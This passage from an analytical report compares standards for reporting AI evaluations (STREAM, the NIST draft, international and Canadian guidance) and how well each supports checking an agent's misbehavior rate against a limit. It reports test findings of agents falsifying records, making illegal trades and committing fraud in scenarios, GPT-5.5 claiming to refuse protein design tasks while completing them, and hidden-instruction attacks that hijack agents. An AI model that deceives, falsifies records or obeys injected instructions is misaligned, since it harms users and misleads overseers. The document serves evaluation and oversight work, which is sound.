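This works badly for rare behavior. Suppose one laboratory finds an agent falsifying records in 3 of 300 runs (1%) and another finds it in 15 of 300 (5%). The second rate is five times the first, and if the runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. With a limit of 2%, the two laboratories would probably reach opposite conclusions about releasing the agent. But the difference is only 4 percentage points, so no flag appears. The second laboratory would have to find at least 19 cases to trigger one.

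The flag can be too sensitive for common behavior. If a model misbehaves half the time, chance alone will make two batches of 100 independent runs differ by more than 5 percentage points in over 40% of comparisons. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't account for this variation.

The summary view could make the problem with rare behavior worse. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*, the view shows the median when a model has several results for one benchmark. If three groups reported misbehavior rates of 0%, 1% and 4% under different configurations, the page would show 1% with no comparability flag. Under a worst-case rule with a limit of 2%, the model would fail because of the 4% result.

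Ghosh and colleagues suggest that later versions could use a different cutoff for each metric. A smaller cutoff would help for misbehavior rates, but it would be better to test whether the difference between them is larger than chance can explain. It would also be better to warn readers when the reported rates fall on opposite sides of a stated limit. The test for chance requires the number of runs behind each rate, and Batzner and colleagues found a sample count in only 30% of rows, even when they gave every format equal weight.

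## STREAM and reporting tied to a risk decision

A report can describe a test in full but omit what the developer would have done about a worse result. If an agent falsified records in 1% of runs, readers may also want to know whether a rate of 5% would have stopped the release, and whether the developer chose that limit before running the test. PREP-Eval, a protocol for running evaluations, has testers write down in advance what would count as success. STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", applies a similar idea to the reports that companies publish with their models.

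### Who wrote it and what it covers

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published the *STREAM (ChemBio)* standard in August 2025. Its eight authors include Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher, and Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Righetti had already written a checklist for analyzing companies' reports on tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Three lead authors each expanded that checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after hearing from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a late draft to score two real model reports, to see whether their scores would be similar.

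The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge and skills, used to assess whether a model could help someone make a weapon. It isn't meant to be sufficient for red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, or for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies.

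Everything has to be in one document. If a benchmark's paper gives human scores and a company's report doesn't repeat them, the report gets no credit for them. This makes reports longer than linking to a shared factsheet would, but readers don't have to assemble the evidence themselves.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades the reporting, not the evaluation. A report can meet the standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues also warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

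### Six groups of criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, what a score would prove, and an example item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of items, answer format, origin of the answer key, and details of the graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, safeguards, and the methods used to bring out its abilities |
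| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or another point of comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, and how the developer reached it |

Some of the criteria are alternatives. For instance, three apply to human graders and three to model graders, so a test that uses only one kind of grader has to meet at most 23.

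Each criterion has a minimum and a list of further details for full credit. A report scores 1 point if it supplies the whole minimum and "all or most" of the further details, and half a point if it supplies only the minimum. If any of the minimum is missing, it scores 0, whatever further details it gives. For example, a report that gives the exact prompts, temperature and token limit, but doesn't say whether the model had any tools, scores 0 for elicitation.

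McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion. They include half points to recognize honest but incomplete efforts.

### What score would have changed the conclusion?

Two of the criteria connect results to a decision. The first, in the threat relevance group, concerns scores that would "rule out" or "rule in" a capability. A score rules out a capability if it is low enough to be strong evidence that the model lacks it, and rules it in if it is high enough to be strong evidence that the model has it.

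At a minimum, the developer says whether the test could provide either kind of evidence, or that it played no part in the risk assessment. For full credit, the developer gives the scores, explains why they matter and says whether it chose them before or after the test.

The paper's example is an invented multiple-choice test on troubleshooting laboratory work, on which people with an undergraduate science degree average 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, because the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only weak evidence of that skill, so more testing is needed.

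This criterion covers the limit in a threshold rule, but not the required level of confidence or the rule's other parts. A model that scored 58%, with an interval from 53% to 63%, would pass a rule that the score must be below 60% but fail a rule that the whole interval must be below 60%. A developer could earn full credit without saying which rule it meant. It could also earn full credit without naming any score, by saying that the test contributed little to the safety assessment, which is tempting after an awkward result.

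The other criterion, on falsification, covers the overall conclusion, which usually rests on several tests. At minimum, the report should state what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. In the paper's example, a fictional developer would have raised the rating if at least three of five conditions held. Two of these were that the model beat the average human expert on two or more benchmarks and that testers got around its safeguards at least 40% of the time.

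For full credit, the developer must also state whether it preregistered these conditions, either publicly or with a credible outsider. As worded, the criterion would give full credit even to a developer that answered no, though readers would then know that it might have set the conditions after seeing the results.

### Versions, safeguards and "sufficient detail"

The one-page summary of STREAM asks whether a report describes elicitation "in sufficient detail". The full text is much more specific. This table covers elicitation and four other criteria that a reader needs for a threshold check:

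| Criterion | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which tested versions were identical to the released model, or that none were; which had their full safeguards | Consistent labels; if the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capability differs |
| Safeguards | What safeguards the model has; whether testers tried to bypass them or used a version without them | Which safeguards were on for each version; how hard testers tried to bypass them; how often refusals affected the test |
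| Elicitation | A brief description of the prompting; how testers generated and selected answers; whether the model had tools or a scaffold; any extra training | How testers designed the prompts, with examples where possible; the tools; the scaffold; limits on time or tokens; sampling settings such as temperature; the data or methods behind any extra training |
| Runs and uncertainty | A confidence interval with its level, or another measure of uncertainty | The number of runs; clearly labeled figures |
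| Alternative conditions | Whether testers tried major variations, and what happened | Whether the report includes the most worrying score under any condition; whether testers checked if the model had trained on the test |

Temperature and token limits count only toward full credit, so a report with half a point for elicitation may contain neither. Even a report with a full point may lack one of them, because graders require only "most" of the further details. (The main text says that evaluators "must" include both, so a strict grader might refuse the point.)

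The guidance on prompts has a similar gap. Developers describe how they designed the prompts and give examples if they can, but they don't have to publish every prompt or the system prompt. A report with full marks might therefore lack the exact wording a reader needs to repeat the illegal-trading test. If a scaffold is already public, such as a standard one in Inspect, developers only have to name it. This saves space and loses little, provided they also give the version and any changes.

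### An interval that may be too narrow

Under STREAM, evaluators report the number of items and the number of runs separately, rather than as a single "number of samples". But they also choose which uncertainty measure to report, and it may not be the one the reader needs.

A report by SecureBio shows the problem. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters off. On the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, the later version scored 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs of the full test. A margin that narrow can only describe how much the score varies when the model answers the same questions again. The standard error for how the model would do on similar questions could be as high as 2.8 percentage points.

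SecureBio gives many of the details in the table, including the reasoning setting, the scaffold for its agent tests and the refusal rates. It also reports that the model outperformed every human expert who took the virology test. In its summary, SecureBio concludes that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", but names no score that would have led to a different conclusion. STREAM was designed to make this link between scores and conclusions visible.

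### Other conditions, other conclusions

Results under alternative conditions can matter more than the main result. The STREAM paper illustrates this criterion with an invented model that scores 47.3% with standard methods. With more scaffolding, higher resource limits and the best of five answers to each question, it scores 63.7%. If this were the troubleshooting test with the 60% line, only the first result would rule out expert-level skill. A developer could publish that result alone and truthfully report that its model scored below the line.

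McCaslin and colleagues give different levels of safeguards and access to tools as examples of major variations. They add in a footnote that changes in how testers sample or generate answers typically aren't enough to meet the criterion. Testing at a second temperature therefore probably wouldn't count, although temperature made a tenfold difference to DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trades. A developer that tested no variations can still meet the main-text version of the criterion by explaining why.

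### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the grades don't show whether anyone tried to follow it. The reports were also among the most detailed available at the time. Some other companies had published either nothing on their leading models or too little to grade.

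For most tests, two of the three authors separately graded each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote where necessary. Only one of them initially assessed the Gemini report, because time was short. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the grades.

These are some of the results, counting both full and partial credit:

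| Report | Test | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Selection from LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test; Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | 5 of 19 for each |

The Claude and Gemini figures are each report's best result on any test. None of the three companies came close to the full compliance that McCaslin and colleagues consider necessary for independent scrutiny.

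The companies left out different things. In the model performance group, only Google gave labeled confidence intervals for the virology test, but it was also the only company to omit the human scores in the baseline group. A developer that followed the best of the three reports on each criterion would have earned at least partial credit on 16 of 23 criteria and full credit on 8.

No report met the other seven, even partially. They included three that Reed and colleagues single out:

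- Example items. Anthropic described one private test only as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps toward making them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.
- Elicitation. The reports contained some basic information but not the detail that readers would need to judge whether testers had brought out the model's full abilities. Developers may have been protecting trade secrets or trying not to help attackers, and STREAM lets an independent party vouch for details too sensitive to publish.
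- Falsification conditions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but didn't state how they would combine to change its conclusion. OpenAI had indicative thresholds for internal use.

The virology test also shows how the choice of method can affect a conclusion. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its older model o1. It said it had used a version with one correct answer per question, but didn't explain how that choice might affect the scores. SecureBio's recommended version, published after OpenAI's report, requires the model to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had missed an improvement in the kind of skill the test was meant to detect.

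Google compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, and Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One comparison is imperfect because the humans took the harder version of the virology test. Gemini's scores look much more worrying compared with the experts' than with an older Gemini model's.

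Reed and colleagues also co-wrote STREAM, and they concede that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades. Their counts are best treated as approximate, and they cover only three documents.

### What has changed since

No one appears to have published a later grading of company reports against STREAM, so the reports for the newest models remain ungraded, although Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. There also appears to be no version of STREAM for cyberattacks, automated AI research or misaligned behavior. GovAI's page for *STREAM (ChemBio)* presents only the chemical and biological standard.

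The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses its own method to grade companies on much more than benchmark reporting. Using evidence up to June 3, 2026, it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but that the frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". If a framework has no such threshold, the company can't report how a result compares with it.

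*Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers some of what STREAM leaves out. It proposes a single format for reports on the risks of models that companies use internally, including the safeguards in place and the risks that remain. The format is meant to satisfy laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice.

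Rule-out scores have become harder to use in biology. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although some difficult ones still separate newer models from older ones. If every leading model beats the experts on an easy test, the test can't rule anything out. Developers then need harder tests or uplift studies, and STREAM provides much less guidance on reporting uplift studies.

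### Rewriting the criteria for a misbehavior test

Suppose a developer wanted to use STREAM to report how often its office agent falsifies records, against a limit of 2%. Some of STREAM's criteria would need almost no changes, but others would give misleading results unless the developer rewrote them.

**Runs and uncertainty.** *Report the number of items, the runs per item, the number of falsifications and a confidence interval for each configuration.* This adds a few counts to the original criterion and works for any test that produces a rate.

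**Model version.** *State whether the tested agent is identical to the released one. If it isn't, report how often the released agent falsifies records on a sample of the same items.* The first sentence is unchanged from STREAM. The second replaces STREAM's estimate of the difference in capability, which can be as simple as comparing how long each version trained. An earlier version is often less capable, but it may misbehave more or less than the final one. In the startup fraud scenario, for example, the earlier Claude Opus releases misbehaved more.

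**Rule-in and rule-out scores.** *State what results would show that the agent is below or above the 2% limit, at what confidence level, and how the scenarios compare with real use.* The original criterion works because failing an easy test can rule out a capability. For misbehavior, the equivalent is a scenario with more pressure or temptation than customers are likely to create. If the agent falsifies nothing in 300 independent runs of such scenarios, the upper bound on its falsification rate in them is about 1%, and it's reasonable to expect a low rate in ordinary use too. The same result in calm scenarios would be weak evidence about how the agent behaves under pressure.

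A high rate in a harsh scenario is weaker evidence. If the agent falsifies records in 18 of 300 runs, the whole interval is above 2%, but researchers may have rewritten the scenario many times to get that result. To show a breach of the limit, the developer needs scenarios that resemble actual use.

The elicitation criterion fails more seriously, because it is meant to reveal "the full range of model capabilities". A capability tester may generate five answers to each question and keep the best one. If an agent falsifies records in 2% of independent runs, the chance of at least one falsification in five runs is 9.6%, so a tester who kept the worst of every five would report nearly five times the per-run rate. The developer would have to report the rate per run, how many scenarios and prompts it tried, and whether the settings match those of the released product.

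Refusals also need different treatment in capability tests and misbehavior tests. In a capability test, a refusal hides what the model can do, so SecureBio gives some scores for all runs and others for only the runs without refusals. In a misbehavior test, refusing may be what the developer wants. If an agent refuses a dishonest request in 60 of 100 runs and falsifies records in 4 of the other 40, its misbehavior rate is 4%. Leaving out the refusals would raise it to 10%.

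A grader also can't treat an agent's refusal as proof that it didn't do the task. In SecureBio's protein design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes stated that it couldn't help and then completed part or all of the task anyway. A developer that adapted STREAM would have to say whether its grader scored the agent's statements or its actions.

The human baselines have no obvious counterpart in this test. Expert scores help readers understand what 60% on a virology test means, but the limit on falsified records depends on how much falsification the developer or a regulator will tolerate, not on how often human bookkeepers falsify records. STREAM allows developers to explain why a human comparison would be uninformative and to offer another reference point, which here could be the 2% limit with the developer's reasons for choosing it.

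## Guidance from government AI institutes

Government AI institutes give advice on the whole evaluation, from choosing a test to storing the logs, including reporting, whereas STREAM scores a finished report. Their guidance is voluntary and mostly describes what evaluators "should" do, with no form to fill in.

One reason to start earlier is that good reporting can't fix a bad test. If a tester rewrites the prompts until a model does well on 30 items and then reports the score on those same items, the score will be too high even if the report describes every step. There is also no single list of correct settings, because the right settings depend on the test's purpose. A tester comparing two models may want to give both the same prompt, but a tester measuring the most each model can do needs to tailor the prompt to each one.

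### The NIST draft

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests advanced AI models. In January 2026 it published a draft called *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software or another model grades. The draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that build, use or test AI systems. In the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST describes good practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge" and asks readers which of the draft's practices are already established.

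The draft has three stages:

1. Define the objectives of the evaluation and select benchmarks.
2. Implement the evaluation and run it.
3. Analyze the results and report them.

The second stage includes the protocol settings, which are the tester's choices about how the model attempts each task. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article, the draft stresses documenting settings such as reasoning effort and temperature. It also gives the example of a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent, so that no model outperforms others just by using more computing power.

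The three practices in the third stage are to analyze results statistically (Practice 3.1), share the details of the evaluation, including transcripts (3.2), and make qualified claims (3.3). A qualified claim goes no further than the test supports. For example, testers would write "the agent falsified records in 1% of runs on these 30 scenarios, at temperature 0.7" rather than "the agent falsifies records 1% of the time."

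These practices cover most of what a reader needs to check a rate, except the threshold rule. But NIST's practices are voluntary, so a developer can claim to follow the draft without committing to publish any particular field. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, presents findings on the reliability of agents. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asked NIST to recognize behavioral safety as a separate kind of evaluation.

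The comment period ended in March 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by late November. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. On November 24, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft from the center, about uplift evaluations. So the center is still producing guidance, although HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an aggregator's version of a news story, claims that it has stopped publishing its regular assessments of models.

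### Advice for outside testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members discussed automated evaluations with industry representatives in San Diego in December 2025. According to NIST (2026), the preliminary consensus from that meeting reflects much of CAISI's work.

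The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft and is mainly for third-party testers who use existing benchmarks. It covers these settings and records:

- **Sampling parameters.** Testers document and justify the temperature, top-p and top-k (which restricts the model to its k likeliest next tokens).
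- **Reasoning effort.** They report the setting alongside the results.
- **Provider and serving details.** They document which company or server ran the model and anything known about how, such as the context length (how much text the model can take in) or quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.
- **Safeguards.** They document whether safeguards were on and why. If they tried to bypass them, they document the methods and the effects.
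- **Trials.** They document the number of runs per item and keep it with the other settings.
- **Aggregation.** They document the metric and how they combined several runs of an item into one score.
- **Prompt templates.** They record the templates, and for every change made while tuning the prompts, they document the reason and the effect on the results.
- **Code version.** They record the commit hash, a code that identifies one exact version of the software.
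- **Logs.** They keep the full inputs, outputs and interactions with the test environment, for both the tested model and any model that graded it. A label on each log shows whether the run was for debugging, development or the final test.

The item on aggregation matters because the same runs can produce very different scores. Suppose an agent falsifies records in one of its five runs of a scenario. The falsification rate is 20% if the runs are averaged, 0% by majority vote, and 100% if only the worst run counts. If a report doesn't name its method, readers can't tell which of these it used. The Network suggests averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment.

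The labels on the logs are also useful. An outsider who has only the logs of the final test can't tell whether the tester ran the test twice and kept the better result. A complete set of labeled logs would include the first attempt, though a dishonest tester could relabel it as a debugging run.

### Tuning on one set and reporting on another

According to the Network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is adjusting the prompts and settings on the same items that produce the final result. It recommends dividing the items into three sets, with a handful (two to five, for example) for exploration, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% held back for the final test.

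A tester could rewrite one set of scenarios until some model misbehaves, then apply the same prompts and settings to scenarios that nobody has tuned. This would help with a problem Lynch and colleagues raised about their fraud scenario, which they had developed largely against two models.

This leaves a much smaller sample for the final test. A developer with 30 scenarios would use six to nine of them in that test. Running nine scenarios 10 times each gives 90 runs, but with a within-item correlation of 0.5 they provide only as much information as about 16 independent runs. Even if the agent never misbehaved in these runs, the upper bound on its misbehavior rate would be about 17%. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set is usually what matters, so a tester with few scenarios should probably write more or tune on fewer.

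The advice to compare a model grader's verdicts with human judgments on a representative sample also needs adapting for rare misbehavior. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, a representative sample of 200 transcripts will contain about two real cases, far too few to estimate how much misbehavior the grader misses. The tester would have to add transcripts known to contain misbehavior, perhaps from deliberately provoked runs, and measure the grader's true positive rate on those.

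### What testers record and what they publish

Most of the Network's instructions use the words "document", "record" or "retain". There are only four things it explicitly tells testers to report: the purpose of the evaluation, the reasoning effort, the uncertainty of the results, and any remarks by the model that it might be in a test.

A tester could therefore follow the document closely and still publish very little. Suppose the tester of an office agent records a temperature of 0, saves the system prompt, and keeps every transcript. The published report gives only a misbehavior rate of 1.0% with an interval, the reasoning effort, and the purpose of the test. A reader couldn't tell that the rate came from temperature 0.

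The Network explains that documenting each change to the protocol "supports transparency" and lets others judge whether the test was fair. They can do so only if they can see the documents, but the Network doesn't state who these others are. They might be the public, a regulator, or a colleague.

Private records are still much better than none, because nobody can later recover a setting such as temperature if the tester didn't write it down. A tester who keeps records can answer a complaint a year later, give an auditor the logs, or publish a setting that turns out to matter.

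The Network's document also has no counterpart to the third stage of the NIST draft. The document's last main section is about debugging, and its guidance on reporting uncertainty is a single bullet point in that section. Its glossary describes preregistration as best practice, but the main text has no instruction to preregister.

### What the Network leaves out

The document is about automated evaluations of models, and the Network describes these as largely tests of capability. It lists the following as out of scope:

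- building new evaluations;
- interpreting results;
- safeguard testing and red teaming, including automated tests of whether a model refuses;
- agentic evaluations;
- assessments that need an expert to judge professional-level work;
- propensity evaluations;
- human uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, which the Network calls an emerging field.

The best-developed international guidance excludes tests of how often an office agent falsifies records, for several reasons. Such a test is a propensity evaluation, it is agentic, and the tester has often built it from scratch. Comparing the resulting rate with a red line is interpretation, which the guidance also excludes.

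The Network excludes agentic evaluations less strictly than the other topics. It thinks that its practices also apply to many of them, but it refers testers to other guidance, including the NIST draft, on scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability. It recommends no other guidance for propensity evaluations. It may address the excluded topics in later publications.

### The Canadian minimum list

ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, addressed reporting directly in a post for the Network. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is meant to apply to evaluators in general, so unlike the Network's longer document it isn't limited to automated tests. It proposes that evaluators disclose at least:

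- the intent of the evaluation and the contexts of use it applies to;
- the method, meaning what they measured and how;
- the model or system they tested, with its settings;
- caveats and limitations, including statistical information about uncertainty;
- any potential conflicts of interest.

Under the third item, ISED lists the model version, the temperature, the system or user prompts, and any other settings that could affect the results. The aim is to let others repeat the evaluation or work out how it relates to their own use of the model. Token limits and tool names would serve the same aim, but ISED doesn't mention them.

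ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and says they should describe how the model would do on a different set of similar questions. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. These limits match the Wilson interval, although ISED doesn't name the method. An evaluator who followed this advice couldn't use the narrow kind of margin that SecureBio gave for GPT-5.5 on the virology test.

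Evaluators should disclose the version and prompt of any model used as a judge, and how far people checked its verdicts. A report could satisfy this request by saying "Two people reviewed 200 transcripts", but readers also need to know how many of the judge's mistakes those people found in order to correct the misbehavior rate.

The minimum list covers conflicts of interest, which the Network's longer document doesn't mention. Evaluators should disclose their relationship with the system's developer or deployer. The seven outside reports that Staufer and colleagues examined all scored zero for integrity and probably wouldn't have met this standard.

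ISED starts from a presumption of transparency, with exceptions for dangerous details and for test items that could leak into training data. It also wants disclosure to be proportionate to the system's risk, and warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The worry about gaming is reasonable, since a developer can pass the EvalEval Coalition's check on decoding settings without reporting the temperature. But a looser rule doesn't prevent this, because a developer that can choose what to disclose can still leave the temperature out.

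### Templates

ISED expects evaluators to use report templates more and points to one from CAISI. It wants templates to stay flexible enough for different kinds of evaluation.

NIST is also drafting templates for documenting datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. Adoption is voluntary, but a developer who claims that its documentation conforms must meet every "shall". NIST plans to submit the final version to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, and it could become the basis of an international standard.

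Using "shall" in voluntary guidance is a good compromise between voluntary advice and compulsory fields, because readers can check a claim of conformity. If the NIST benchmark draft used "shall" for the temperature and the number of runs, a developer could ignore the draft but couldn't truthfully claim to follow it while leaving out those details.

However, the templates won't help much with misbehavior rates. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters. They leave out whole systems, including filters that check a model's output, because they consider practices for documenting systems less mature. The templates therefore don't cover an office agent's scaffold, tools or safeguards. Amironesei and Dunietz ask for suggestions on how to widen the scope without having to cover everything, and say NIST hasn't found a principled boundary. A separate NIST draft on evaluation,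 which NIST (2026) calls the TEVV-Athlon framework, was open for comment until October 6.

### CAISI's own reporting

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how an institute reports its own tests. GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model with public weights, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable such model at its release in June 2026. The assessment is dated July 8, several months after the NIST draft. The Network's document came out the same month, so it would be unfair to grade the assessment against it.

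Most of the configuration is in an appendix on the evaluation setup, with some more in the descriptions of the benchmarks. This table compares them with the nine configuration fields:

| Field | What CAISI gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GLM-5.2 in a compressed format called FP8 | Exact releases of the American models used for comparison |
| Sampling settings | "Developer-recommended" temperature and top-p | The values |
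| Reasoning effort and token limit | Maximum thinking for GLM-5.2; budgets for the main agent tests | The limit on output length; reasoning effort for the American models |
| Prompts | The text of a prompt added for mathematics | The system prompt |
| Scaffold and tools | The standard ReAct agent in Inspect, adapted for one test | The software version and the adaptations |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, by model and type of test | Details of the filters |
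| Test environment | A short description of each benchmark | The contents of private tests |
| Items and runs | Number of items for 7 of 12 benchmarks | Runs per item for the main results |
| Grader | Whether a model graded the answers, for several tests | The grading models' names, prompts and error rates |

The strongest part explains how CAISI ran the model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, and it names the types of chip it used. It chose the FP8 version because Z.ai appears to serve it to its own users. To rule out setup mistakes, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

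The safeguards section is nearly as good. CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external filters turned off but their refusal training still in place. It turned the filters on for the safeguard tests, to match what the public gets. Readers can therefore tell which results describe the publicly available versions.

An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step, so its total input includes many repeated tokens. For its token budgets, CAISI counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23%, and total input tokens, including repeats, at 2%. An agent with 200,000 output tokens, 400,000 unique input tokens and 10 million total input tokens has used 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000, or 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allowed on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software.

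The most surprising gap is the sampling settings, which CAISI gives only as "developer-recommended". That is a sensible choice, and readers can look up the values on Z.ai's page, but Z.ai could change the page, and printing the values would have taken one line. CAISI clearly knows that such details matter, because it mentions that scores in mathematics were 5–10% lower without the added prompt, and that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

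### Working out the missing runs

In one case, a reader can work out the number of runs from the scores. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% ± 0.8 on a set of 30 mathematics problems. One attempt at each problem couldn't produce that score, because a single mistake would lower it to 96.7%. But 207 correct answers out of 210 would give 98.6% and, if all 210 answers are independent, a standard error of 0.8 points. The other models' scores and margins on that test also fit 210 answers, so CAISI probably ran each problem seven times.

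If that's right, the margin treats seven attempts at one problem as attempts at seven different problems. With a within-item correlation of 0.5, the standard error for similar problems would be twice as large, at 1.6 points. NIST's own report on statistical models, published earlier in the year, explains how to avoid this mistake.

GPT-5.5 got every answer right on the same test, and CAISI reports its score as 100.0 ± 0.0. The textbook method has again produced a zero-width interval, although a perfect score on 30 problems is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% on similar problems. This is unlikely to mislead many readers about a mathematics test, but a misbehavior rate reported as "0.0 ± 0.0" would look like proof of safety.

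The assessment contains a very similar result. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using 31 publicly known attacks and four malicious tasks. Before the final test, it used a separate set of scenarios to choose the best attack for each combination of model, task and route. This follows the Network's advice on splitting the data, and it makes the test harder to pass than if it used an attack picked at random. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2.

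CAISI doesn't state how many runs produced this result. If it ran each of the 12 combinations of task and route once, the true rate could be as high as 22%. If it ran each one 25 times and the runs were independent, the upper bound would be about 1%. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell whether the result rules out a rate above 2%, for example.

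## The standards compared field by field

None of the eleven main reporting standards requires everything a reader needs to check a misbehavior rate against a threshold. STREAM comes nearest, but a report could earn full marks under STREAM without giving the temperature, and no standard has a place for a complete threshold rule. The table compares the standards on the nine configuration fields and the threshold rule, using these marks:

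- Req: a report can't fully meet the standard without this information.
- Rec: the standard names this information, but a report can leave it out and still comply.
- Gen: only a broader phrase, such as "experimental details", covers it.
- A dash: nothing in the standard covers it.

Some columns have two parts. If a standard treats the parts differently, the cell has two marks in the same order as the heading.

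| Standard | Model version | Sampling | Reasoning effort / token limit | Prompts | Scaffold and tools | Safeguards | Test environment | Items / runs | Grader | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Rec | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | — |
| REFORMS | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Rec / Gen | Gen | — |
| NeurIPS checklist | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | — |
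| EvalCards | Gen | — | — | Gen | — | — | Gen | — | Gen | — |
| Eval Factsheets | — | Rec | Gen / Rec | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Rec / Gen | Rec | — |
| Audit Cards | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Rec | Rec | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen |
| Every Eval Ever | Rec | Rec | Rec | Rec | Rec | — | Rec | Gen | Rec | — |
| Evaluation Cards | Rec | Rec | Rec | Rec | Rec | Gen | Gen | Gen / Rec | Gen | — |
| STREAM | Req | Rec | Gen / Rec | Rec | Req | Req | Gen | Req / Rec | Req | Rec (limit only) |
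| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Gen | Rec | Rec | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | Gen | — |
| International Network† | Rec | Rec | Rec / Gen | Rec | Gen | Rec | Gen | Gen / Rec | Rec | — |

† Apart from reasoning effort, these marks are for what testers should record, which they don't necessarily have to publish.

Only STREAM's row has Req marks. Six standards name the sampling settings but none strictly requires them, even though changing the temperature alone changed one model's rate of illegal trades tenfold. The test environment is covered even less, since only Every Eval Ever names any part of it (the sandbox where an agent acts).

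### Phrases that could mean anything

Many of the marks depend on how to read a vague phrase. For example, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells testers to record "all relevant protocol settings", such as inference settings, prompt templates and scoring configurations, because the logs may otherwise be impossible to interpret or reproduce later. The token limit is clearly relevant by that reasoning, but testers decide for themselves what is relevant, and someone who had never seen a token limit distort a result might not record it. The token limit therefore gets a Gen, while the temperature gets a Rec because the document names it elsewhere.

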